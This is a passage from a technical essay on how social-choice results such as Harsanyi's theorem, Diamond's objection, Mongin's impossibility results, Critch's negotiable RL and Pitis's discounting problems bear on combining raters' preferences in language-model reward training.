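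This is the pattern of the Allais paradox, a challenge to expected utility theory, and some philosophers regard it as rational. The number a developer gets from such a rater depends on which gambles the questions use, so there is no single set of utilities to add to Ben's.

### Raters who cannot compare two answers

A rater who cannot decide between two answers still has to click on one. If the rater picks at random, the recorded choices look like indifference, and the fitted scores come out equal. Slightly improving one answer can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the two. If Ana is indifferent between A and B, correcting a spelling mistake in A should make her prefer A. She will probably still be undecided after the correction if she is unable to weigh brevity against the warning.

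*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* uses a set of utility functions to represent a person who doesn't rank every pair of lotteries. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does, and reserves judgment when the functions disagree. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem for such people in 2015. In their version, the social ranking may also have a set of utility functions. If it ranks x at least as high as y whenever everyone does, each of its functions is a weighted sum of functions chosen from the individuals' sets, one per person. No weight is negative and at least one is positive. If the social ranking only has to be indifferent between x and y whenever everyone is (Pareto indifference), each person can enter the sum twice, once with a positive weight and once with a negative weight.

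Suppose Ana can only say that B is worth between 0.8 and 0.95 to her, and Ben can only say that A is worth between 0.3 and 0.5 to him. With equal weights on the scale used before, B leads A by 0.3 to 0.65, and with $\beta$ at 2 training multiplies B's odds by 1.8 to 3.7. If Ana's range for B started at 0.4 instead of 0.8, A could come out ahead. Every reward in the range is consistent with the theorem, so the developer has to choose one on other grounds.

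The same paper adds a condition called Pareto\*, which says that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the social ranking must not either. If there are two outcomes that everybody's functions all rank the same way, this is equivalent to requiring that every combination of individual functions, one per person, has a weighted sum in the social set. When every rater declines to compare two lotteries, Pareto\* requires the social ranking to leave them uncompared too. A reward model cannot do this because it gives each output a number, so it has to rank one of the lotteries higher or treat them as equal.

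Completeness is therefore not essential to the additive form, and neither is continuity. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends Harsanyi's result to cases without either axiom. Training on a single reward number still requires a complete ranking, even if the raters do not provide one.

### Diamond's coin toss

Expected utility is more controversial for the social ranking than for individuals. The best-known objection is in Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Suppose Carla and Dev both need a medicine, but there is only one dose. Giving it to Carla is worth 1 to her and 0 to Dev, and giving it to Dev is worth the reverse. If the two awards are equally good, the independence axiom implies that a fair coin toss between them is as good as either. Diamond thought the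 toss was better because it gives both people a chance. Mongin notes that Sen developed the criticism in 1970.

The objection does not challenge Harsanyi's other premises. Carla and Dev can both follow expected utility, and Pareto principles do not rank the toss against a sure award, because switching between them helps one person and harms the other. Adding the two expected utilities and their product gives Diamond's ranking, with 1 for a sure award and 1.25 for the toss. When utilities are never negative, this formula also satisfies strong Pareto, and it violates only the premise that the social ranking follows expected utility.

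*Nonlinear social welfare functions* (Harsanyi, 1974) was the first version of Harsanyi's 1975 reply to Sen. He asked in its subtitle whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", and answered that they do not. He also said that giving randomisation a moral role of its own leads to policies that few people would accept. The formula can produce such a policy. Once the coin has landed in Carla's favour, giving her the dose scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.25, so an official who applies the formula afresh each time never hands over the medicine.

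Diamond's defenders can reply that the official should remember the first toss, since Dev has already had his chance. But then "Carla gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Carla gets the dose without one" are different outcomes. An expected-utility ranking can rank the first higher, so independence no longer conflicts with Diamond's judgment. Broome treats the example this way and counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. If Dev is worse off for being passed over without a chance, his utility includes the unfairness, and Harsanyi's sum counts it. If the unfairness is bad but makes nobody worse off, Pareto indifference fails, because the two outcomes are equally good for Carla and Dev but not equally good socially.

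McCarthy and colleagues show that rejecting expected utility for the social ranking is not enough to support Diamond. Their argument doesn't assume expected utility. It uses a condition called Two-Stage Anonymity, under which swapping people's positions in one of the two lotteries in a mixture leaves the mixture equally good. We can treat a sure award to Carla as an even mixture of "Carla gets it" with itself. Swapping the names in one half gives the fair coin toss, so the toss and the sure award are equally good.

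The paper's preferred derivation of the condition starts from a broader principle, that two lotteries are equally good if they give each pattern of well-being the same probability, ignoring who is who. In Diamond's example, both options are certain to leave one person with the dose and one without, so the principle makes them equally good. Diamond's defender has to reject this principle as well, and has a reason to, because a chance is something a particular person has or lacks.

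The same limit applies to a developer who thinks it fair for a model to alternate between Ana's preferred style and Ben's. If both styles have the same reward, the reward term gives every mixture of them the same value, including the policy that always uses Ana's. The developer could favour alternation by making the reward depend on past answers too.

### The drift penalty

The full training objective does favour some mixtures, because it penalises the policy for moving away from the base model. The penalty depends on the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, so the objective is not linear in the probabilities. In one example, the rewards are 1.4 for A and 1.9 for B (the sums of Ana's and Ben's risk utilities), $\beta$ is 2, and the base model gives each answer half the time.

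| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Always B | 1.9 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 1.65 | 0 | 1.65 |

Always giving B scores higher than always giving A. If we mix each policy half and half with "always B", the first policy doesn't change, but the second becomes an even mixture of A and B, which scores higher than "always B". Independence rules out this reversal. The raters' utilities and the reward satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, but the training objective's ranking of policies does not.

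We can also write the penalty as a deduction of $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from each answer's reward. The deduction depends on how often the policy gives the answer, so no fixed list of rewards reproduces it.

If A and B had equal rewards, the objective would rank the even mixture above either answer alone, as Diamond would. But this ranking doesn't reflect fairness, because if the base model gave A 90 per cent of the time, the best policy would do the same.

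The penalty can also override a unanimous preference. Suppose the base model refuses 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives A, the only other response available. Both raters prefer A to a refusal. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.01, whereas always giving A scores about −0.90, because the penalty outweighs the reward of 1.4. The best policy gives A about 14 per cent of the time and refuses the rest of the time.

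A developer can defend the penalty as a precaution, since the reward model's scores are less reliable for answers unlike those that raters saw. On this view, the reward alone defines the social ranking, and Harsanyi's premises apply to it. The developer can then claim that the reward is consistent with the raters' unanimous preferences, but would still have to check whether the trained policy is too.

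Aouad and colleagues explain that, without the penalty, two rewards that rank all outputs the same way lead to the same best policies. Risk utility still matters in that case, because the ranking of outputs by summed utility depends on the sizes of the raters' utilities.

### Rewards that accumulate over many steps

A model that books a trip or repairs a program takes many actions, and its reward may accumulate along the way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem for this setting. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, and the environment moves it to a new state with some probability. Each of $k$ reward functions, which could belong to $k$ raters, assigns a number $R_i(s,a)$ to every step. A policy's value under $R_i$ is the expected sum of these numbers, with later steps discounted.

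Suppose some rule combines the $k$ values into a ranking of policies, and a single reward function reproduces that ranking. Then a weighted sum also reproduces it:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a).$$

The result has three conditions.

- The single reward must work in the same environment, with the same discount factor, and all $k$ rewards must share that factor.
- The ranking may depend only on the $k$ values, so it treats two policies as equally good if every rater's reward does. This does the work of Pareto indifference.
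- The single reward must rank all policies correctly, including those that are far from the best.

No condition requires the ranking to favour what all the raters favour, so the weights may be negative.

The theorem does not follow directly from Harsanyi's, which covers a finite set of outcomes and all lotteries over them. Here an outcome is a whole sequence of states and actions, there may be infinitely many outcomes, and the only lotteries available are those that some policy can produce in the given environment. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's result can fail under these conditions. Their proof represents each policy by a vector listing the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's value under a reward is then a dot product, as the expected utility of a lottery was in the proof for finitely many outputs. The policies' vectors fill enough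 of the flat space they lie in that an equality holding for all of them holds throughout that space, and the weights then follow by linear algebra.

Many rules that a developer might want fail the test. One rule ranks the more helpful of two policies higher if both reach a harmlessness threshold, and the more harmless one higher if either falls short. A single reward can reproduce that ranking only if the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards rank policies alike or all policies fall on the same side of the threshold. Ranking policies by the lowest of the raters' values also fails, unless the same rater's value is always the lowest.

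These results concern whole rankings of policies. If the developer cares only about which policy comes first, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones.

A second theorem in the paper concerns attitudes to risk. Suppose a rater's risk utility is the square root of the total reward over a task. Without discounting, a step with a reward of 4 adds 2 to the rater's utility if it comes first, but only about 0.76 if the total is already 5. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect that difference. Skalse and Abate prove that if two such rewards put all possible sequences in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals can differ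 only in zero point and unit. Such a reward therefore cannot represent the usual formulas for risk aversion. The rater may still follow expected utility over whole tasks, so Harsanyi's own premise can hold for a rater whom the multi-step theorem does not cover.

The restriction disappears in some environments shaped like a tree, where no two paths lead to the same state. Writing a single answer is one example if each state is the text so far, and a developer who scores only finished answers can transform the scores freely. Skalse and Abate consider this exception unhelpful in general, because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward may not work in a different one. A developer knows exactly how adding a word changes a text, but not how an agent's actions will affect outside websites.

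### Aggregation without expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues remove the expected-utility premise altogether, but they start with more information than Harsanyi did. They assume a single ranking of prospects that applies to everyone and allows comparisons between people, such as placing Ana's prospect above Ben's. They use two conditions besides Two-Stage Anonymity. The first is that two lotteries are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both. The second is that the social ranking follows the individual one when lotteries guarantee that everyone will be equally well off.

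These conditions determine the social ranking completely. To evaluate a lottery $L$, we average the prospects $P_i(L)$ that it gives to the $n$ people,

$$p_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(L),$$

and rank $L$ where the individual ranking puts $p_L$. The proof mixes together all the versions of $L$ that result from exchanging people's positions. By Two-Stage Anonymity, the mixture is as good as $L$, and in it everybody faces the prospect $p_L$. It is therefore as good as a lottery in which everyone faces $p_L$ and all have the same level of well-being whatever happens, and the individual ranking applies to lotteries of that kind.

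If the individual ranking follows expected utility, the social ranking follows the expected sum of utilities with equal weights. If the individual ranking is incomplete, so is the social ranking. If the individual ranking puts avoiding the worst levels before everything else, the social ranking gives priority to the worst-off person.

In Carla and Dev's example, outputs A and B each give one of them 1 and the other 0, and C gives both 0.4. The verdict changes if these numbers are levels of well-being and both people square probabilities, as the cautious person does. Each then values a coin flip between A and B at 0.25 and C at 0.4. Both prefer C, and the social ranking also places it above the coin flip. Choosing C therefore reflects their own caution, whereas it went against both people's preferences when the numbers were risk utilities.

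But the social ranking can now violate strong Pareto. Suppose Dev has 1 whatever happens, and Carla can have either 0.4 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. Carla prefers the certain 0.4. The averaged prospect is then an even chance of 1 or 0.4, which has a value of 0.55. If she takes the gamble instead, it is a three-quarters chance of 1 and otherwise 0, which has a value of about 0.56. The social ranking therefore places the gamble higher, even though Carla is the only person affected and prefers the certain option. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their conditions, Pareto principles of this strength are essentially equivalent to independence for the individual ranking.

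Dropping expected utility creates practical problems for training. If the individual ranking violates independence, the social ranking does too, so the developer needs an objective other than expected reward. The method also requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk and a common measure of well-being, and pairwise choices between answers don't provide either. Finally, the conditions apply to exchanges of position between people, even when no available answer would produce them. McCarthy and colleagues accept that their theorem requires ranking possibilities that are logically coherent but not feasible.

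## Raters who differ in beliefs or in patience

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. This is reasonable for a coin toss between answers A and B, because Ana and Ben both know the odds. But when they judge an answer by its effects on readers, each relies on an estimate of those effects, and the estimates can differ.

Suppose Ana and Ben want exactly the same things. Both think that leaving out the warning saves each reader one unit of trouble, but does 100 units of harm if the headache is a sign of serious illness. Ana puts the chance of that at 0.1 per cent, so she scores A above B by 0.9. Ben puts it at 5 per cent, so he scores A below B by 4. Their summed scores put B ahead by 3.1. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, A is better by 0.5 on the values they both hold, and B comes out ahead only because Ben's error is larger than Ana's.

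Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of decisions keeps beliefs and values apart. An option, which Savage calls an act, gives an outcome $a(s)$ for each possible state of the world $s$. Person $i$ ranks acts by

$$\sum_s P_i(s)\, u_i\big(a(s)\big),$$

where $P_i$ contains the person's beliefs and $u_i$ their tastes. Harsanyi's theorem covers the case in which all the $P_i$ are the same.

### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two men who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win.

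| | First man | Second man | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| Duel, as each man expects it to go | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both men prefer to fight, so a rule that follows unanimous preferences ranks the duel first, even though the total is −4 whoever wins. A man gains from fighting only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, which cannot be true of both men. If the two men rated a model's advice on their quarrel, each would give "fight" a score of 0.10 and "make peace" a score of 0, so a reward that added up their scores would favour fighting.

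Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious unanimity, meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to end the traditional way of life. The other group loves the old ways and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an outsider who wants to act on the people's preferences must also adopt their reasons, which conflict here. The outsider may still decide to build the bridge, but has to decide which group is right.

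Gilboa and his co-authors are similarly cautious about the duel. They say that the men's agreement gives society no reason to endorse it, but they do not say that anyone should stop it.

### The impossibility results

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that following unanimous preferences causes problems when beliefs differ, and Mongin proved a version for Savage's theory in 1995. Stating the result informally, Mongin assumes that the individuals and the social ranking all satisfy Savage's axioms, and that people differ enough in both beliefs and tastes. If the social ranking respects unanimity, it must then copy one person's beliefs or one person's utility function. No social ranking can satisfy strong Pareto under these assumptions.

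The conflict comes from Pareto indifference, which requires the social ranking to treat two options as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Suppose Ana prefers one outcome to another, and Ben is indifferent between them. Call the outcome she prefers Ana's prize. Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 30 per cent, so she is indifferent between getting her prize if it rains and getting it with a 30 per cent chance from a machine whose odds everyone accepts. Ben is also indifferent, because neither option affects him. The social ranking must therefore treat the two options as equally good, and if it gives Ana's prize any value, it must use 30 per cent as the chance of rain. If Ben thinks the chance is 60 per cent, the same argument with a prize for Ben requires the ranking to use 60 per cent. It cannot use both figures, so it must give at least one of the prizes no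 value.

When raters disagree about facts, a developer must give up one of three things: evaluating answers with a single set of beliefs, following the raters' unanimous preferences between uncertain options, or counting every rater. According to Mongin, most writers would give up unanimity.

### Restricting the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues require unanimity only for options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, they must tie in the social ranking. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the social utility function is a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions and the social beliefs are a linear combination of their beliefs. The proof assumes that people can always divide an event into less likely ones.

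The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, but the result for beliefs is more surprising. The proof for beliefs starts from events that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. Everyone is indifferent between a bet on such an event and a bet against it, so the social ranking must also assign it a probability of 50 per cent. The rest of the proof extends this agreement to all other events.

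If the two duellists' beliefs get equal weight, each man has an even chance of winning and an expected value of −2, so the duel ranks below peace. The weights on beliefs can also differ from the weights on tastes. If a developer has evidence that Ana is better informed about headaches, they can put 95 per cent of the weight on her estimate and 5 per cent on Ben's. The combined estimate is then about 0.35 per cent, and A is better than B by about 0.65 for each of them. Ben's wishes still count as much as Ana's. To do this, the developer has to ask raters separately about the facts and about how good each possible outcome would be, because a single choice between A and B mixes the two.

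An average of beliefs can go badly wrong when people have different evidence, as can the sum of two judges' scores for releasing an answer. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white balls, and each sees only their own. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls are white, and the two are asked whether they have drawn an even number of white balls between them. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks this is only 10 per cent likely, because the other person must have drawn one too. If both say 10 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, but both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

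*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted principle requires society to follow unanimous preferences even when those preferences rest on this kind of private information. Mongin and Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance. Mongin notes that it disappears in the urn case once each person hears the other's estimate, as it did for the judges once they shared their evidence.

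*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different restriction, under which a unanimous preference counts only if a single belief would justify it for everyone. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. The duel fails this test. But suppose Ana and Ben both prefer answer A to a refusal, and both would still prefer it if they thought 1 per cent of readers were seriously ill. Their agreement then counts, although their actual estimates are 0.1 and 5 per cent.

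Mongin would also discount some agreements between people who accept all the same facts. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life easier for the poor. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both support the bridge on balance. Mongin denies that their agreement should bind anyone.

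If he is right, Harsanyi's theorem faces a problem even when people agree about the facts. Raters often like the same answer for different reasons, one for its brevity and another for its tone, and their agreement would no longer be a reason to reward it. The paper on no-betting dominance gives a reason to resist this conclusion. Unlike incompatible beliefs, which may mean that somebody is mistaken, tastes cannot be wrong. Nobody in the second bridge example has to be mistaken, so a weighted sum of the two groups' utilities is a reasonable way to evaluate the bridge.

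### Raters who give a range

People rarely have exact probabilities, so it might help to let Ana and Ben state ranges, a case Danan and colleagues studied in 2016. Ana might think the rate of serious illness could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and Ben anywhere from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The social ranking can then respect unanimity and count them both if it uses rates from the overlap, between 0.5 and 1 per cent. If the ranges do not overlap, one of the two has to get a weight of zero.

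Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each person has a function $c_i$ that is zero for the most plausible probability distributions and larger for less plausible ones. The person ranks act $f$ at least as high as act $g$ if, for every distribution $p$,

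$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(f(s)) + c_i(p) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(g(s)).$$

A large $c_i(p)$ makes the inequality easy to satisfy, so implausible distributions have little influence.

Suppose the social ranking has the same form, with its own function $c_0$, and respects unanimous preferences, and that everyone has a prize of their own, as Ana does. Nakamura proves that social utility is then a weighted sum with non-negative weights $\alpha_i$, and that $c_0(p) \ge \alpha_i c_i(p)$ for every person and every $p$. Since $c_0$ is zero for at least one distribution, $c_i$ must be zero there too for everyone with a positive weight, so these people must share a most plausible distribution. If Ana's best guess is 1 per cent and Ben's is 1.1 per cent, one of them gets no weight, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

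*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that Pareto\*, which rules out social comparisons that no individual makes, is incompatible with respecting people's tastes, even when everyone has the same set of possible beliefs. Asking raters for ranges may make their answers more honest, but factual disagreements still have to be settled.

### Weights that follow the better predictor

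Critch and his co-authors keep unanimity and give up the single set of beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, consider two principals who choose a policy for a shared machine before it has observed anything. Each evaluates the policy by their own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both of them by those beliefs. Every such policy maximises

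$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

for some non-negative weights, where $\mathbb{E}_1$ is an average taken with the first principal's probabilities and $\mathbb{E}_2$ one taken with the second's.

The weights in this formula are fixed, but their effect changes as the machine makes observations. Each average runs over all the histories that the machine might go through, and each history counts in proportion to the probability that the principal gave it. Suppose the machine has taken actions $a$ and made observations $o$. Its next action must then maximise

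$$w_1\,P_1(o\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

Here $P_i(o\mid a)$ is the probability that principal $i$ assigned to those observations in advance, given the machine's actions. The principal who predicted the observations better gains influence over what the machine does next. If both principals have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

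Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each expects 27 from this bet, compared with 20 from an equal split.

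No fixed weights on their utilities can produce the bet. With equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. It is certain to give Alice the whole cake only if her weight is more than twice Bob's, and then it does so whatever the colour. Under the shifting formula, equal starting weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour when the cake turns out to be red.

Small differences in belief can compound over many observations. If one principal gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about 38 after 20 observations.

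Desai and colleagues tested the formula in a simulated grid called FrozenLake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that the agent's moves always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that one move in five fails. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set out for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

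The experiment also tracked what the losing principal expected. In the world without failures, the principal who wanted goal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected much less. Desai and colleagues note that a losing party may then be tempted to end the cooperation. Their theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs from the start and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, because people usually revise their opinions when they learn that others disagree.

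The shifting formula accepts spurious unanimity. Both duellists expect to gain, so a machine that serves them under this rule cannot simply choose peace.

### When the model knows more than its principals

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that the outcome of this bargain is "socially suboptimal" when the machine has better information than its principals. Suppose that in the cake example the robot correctly assigns equal probabilities to red and green. The bet is then worth an expected 15 to each person, less than the 20 each would get from the split. Alice and Bob both expect 27 from the bet only because at least one of them has the probabilities wrong.

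Pitis concludes that it would be worth trying to reconcile the principals' probabilities. One way is to evaluate each person's utility with the machine's probabilities, so that Harsanyi's theorem applies again. The sum of utilities then uses informed preferences, as Harsanyi recommended, but it is only as good as the machine's probabilities.

The shifting formula is easier to defend if its purpose is to secure an agreement. Critch and Russell want to make a shared system attractive enough that companies or states do not race to build their own. A party that trusts its own forecast may refuse to join if the machine relies on someone else's. Hired raters are in a different position because they don't own the model and have made no bet with each other. If Ana is better at predicting how many readers are seriously ill, that is a reason to trust her forecasts, but not to give more weight to her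 preference for short answers.

### An objective that postpones work for ever

People who agree about the facts may still differ in patience. Reinforcement learning usually represents patience with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much. The multi-step theorem of Skalse and Abate assumes that all raters have the same factor, and Pitis shows the problems that arise when their factors differ.

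In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for each step of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 0.3 for each step of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds each plan's values under the two objectives.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
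| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers tomorrow, so it plays again. It never starts working and ends up with the worst plan in the table, although it chose the best available plan every day.

The same thing could happen to a coding agent that serves two raters. Ana cares mostly about quick fixes that work today, and Ben cares about keeping the code easy to maintain. If the agent makes a new plan each day with fixed weights, it may always choose another quick fix and put off the cleanup until the next day.

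Pitis's impossibility theorem generalises the example. It shows that no social ranking that depends only on the current state and what may happen next can meet all of the following conditions. Each rater's ranking and the social ranking must satisfy expected utility and dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. If every rater is indifferent between two options, the social ranking must rank them equally (Pareto indifference). The rule for combining rankings must work for any set of individual rankings, and every rater must have some influence on the result.

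The proof resembles the argument about rain. Suppose two plans differ only from tomorrow on, and only for Ana. Let $D$ be the difference in their value to her tomorrow, $w_1$ her weight and $\gamma_1$ her discount factor. If we add up the raters' weighted values today, the plans differ in social value by $w_1\gamma_1 D$. If we instead take the social value tomorrow and discount it by the social factor $\gamma$, they differ by $\gamma w_1 D$. The two results must be equal, so $\gamma = \gamma_1$. The same argument for Ben gives $\gamma = \gamma_2$, which is impossible if Ana's and Ben's discount factors differ.

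### Pitis's repair and its cost

Pitis lets the weights depend on the past. After each step, the rule multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1. On the first day, play adds 0.5 and putting off work for a day subtracts 0.3, so the agent plays. The weights then fall to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, another day of play would add 0.25 and the delay would subtract 0.27, so the agent starts working. Work's weight relative to play's keeps growing with each step, so the agent never goes back to playing.

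The reward now depends on when the action happens as well as on the state and the action itself, but the developer needs to store only one extra number per objective. The theorem does not determine the social discount factor, and Pitis leaves that choice open as a normative question.

The repair is worse for the people involved. After ten steps, play has only about 0.3 per cent of its original weight relative to work. Ana's wishes for next month would have almost no influence on the coding agent, even if she cares about quick fixes as much then as she does now. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period, because people's preferences on the first day determine everything that follows.

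He suggests two compromises that give up some consistency over time. One resets the weights after a fixed number of steps. In the example, the first day's decision-maker values playing once and then working for 30 steps more than always working, whatever happens afterwards. The other, which he calls historical discounting, gradually replaces the old weights with current ones. He tests it on a variant in which the agent comes to value occasional play. If the first day's preferences always apply, the agent plays once and then always works, which is worth 3.20 by those preferences. If each day's preferences apply only on that day, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, worth about 2.64. With a retention factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, worth about 3.11.

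A developer can ignore these problems if raters judge only single finished answers. On longer tasks, the developer can have raters score the whole task at the end and let the policy see everything it has done so far. The policy can then learn to play once and start working, but the developer has still chosen to count only the raters' valuations at the start of the task.

Pitis asks whether there is an objectively correct level of patience, as there may be correct probabilities, but does not answer the question. If there isn't, a developer has less justification for overriding Ana's impatience than for correcting her estimate of how many readers are ill. But some apparent impatience comes from beliefs. If Ana thinks there is a 50 per cent chance each day that someone will cancel the project, she will value future work on it as if her discount factor were 0.5. A developer who knows that the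 project will continue can correct that belief and then find out how patient she really is.

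## What a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons adds up

Harsanyi's sum requires a utility function for each rater, but standard training fits a single set of scores to all the raters' choices. To see how those scores combine the raters' preferences, suppose for now that the developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt and the reward model can give each answer any score.

### Borda scores

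Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws the two answers in each comparison, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of choices between $y$ and $z$ that go to $y$. Write $\sigma(t)$ for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The Bradley–Terry fit chooses the scores $r$ that minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to this quantity. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

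$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is $y$'s Borda score, the chance that it beats a randomly drawn alternative. The left-hand side is the win rate predicted from the fitted rewards. Every answer is compared with the same distribution of alternatives, so the predicted win rate is the same increasing function of reward for each, and an answer with a higher reward also has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They add that, in an idealised version of the last training stage, the answers whose probability rises most relative to the base model are also those with the highest Borda scores.

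If rater $i$ chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities $u_i$, the Borda score of $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(u_i(y)-u_i(z)\big)\big].$$

This sum weights raters equally, as Harsanyi's can, but each rater's term lies between 0 and 1 no matter how much the rater cares. Each term also depends on the other answers in the pool. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The raters choose without error, and the developer compares each pair equally often.

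| | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above A, although most raters prefer A to B. B's lead comes entirely from its wins over C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the pool from which the developer draws answers, A gets a higher reward than B. A language model that produces many paraphrases of C can therefore change which of A and B ranks higher. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that the Bradley–Terry fit is sensitive to such near-copies.

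Developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the minority votes as noise. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the fit then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, this puts A first. But the table doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers A to B, so neither rule can track average utility. If the 60 per cent are nearly indifferent between A and B, B probably has the higher average. If they care a great deal and the others don't, A has the higher average.

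### Raters who agree about every lottery

The fit can depart from Harsanyi's sum even when the raters agree about everything. Under the assumption most favorable to the procedure, choices reveal risk utility, so each rater's score for an answer is their risk utility measured in units of their own noise. Suppose also that half of the raters are careless and half are careful.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Position of the middle answer |
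|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% of the way up |
| Careful raters | 0 | 3 | 9 | 33% of the way up |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 1.13 | 2.74 | 41% of the way up |

The two groups rank every lottery over these answers the same way. Both find the middle answer exactly as good as a one-third chance of the best answer and a two-thirds chance of the worst. Any weighted sum of their utilities also puts the middle answer a third of the way from the worst to the best. The pooled fit puts it higher, because mixing careless and careful choices produces a non-logistic curve that no single set of scores can reproduce.

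Every rater prefers a lottery with a 37 per cent chance of the best answer, and otherwise the worst, to the middle answer. Under the fitted reward, the lottery is worth about 1.02 and the middle answer 1.13, so the ranking is reversed. Unanimity over lotteries therefore fails, even though the fitted reward orders the three finished answers correctly and the developer has unlimited data.

### A small gain for most raters and a large loss for the rest

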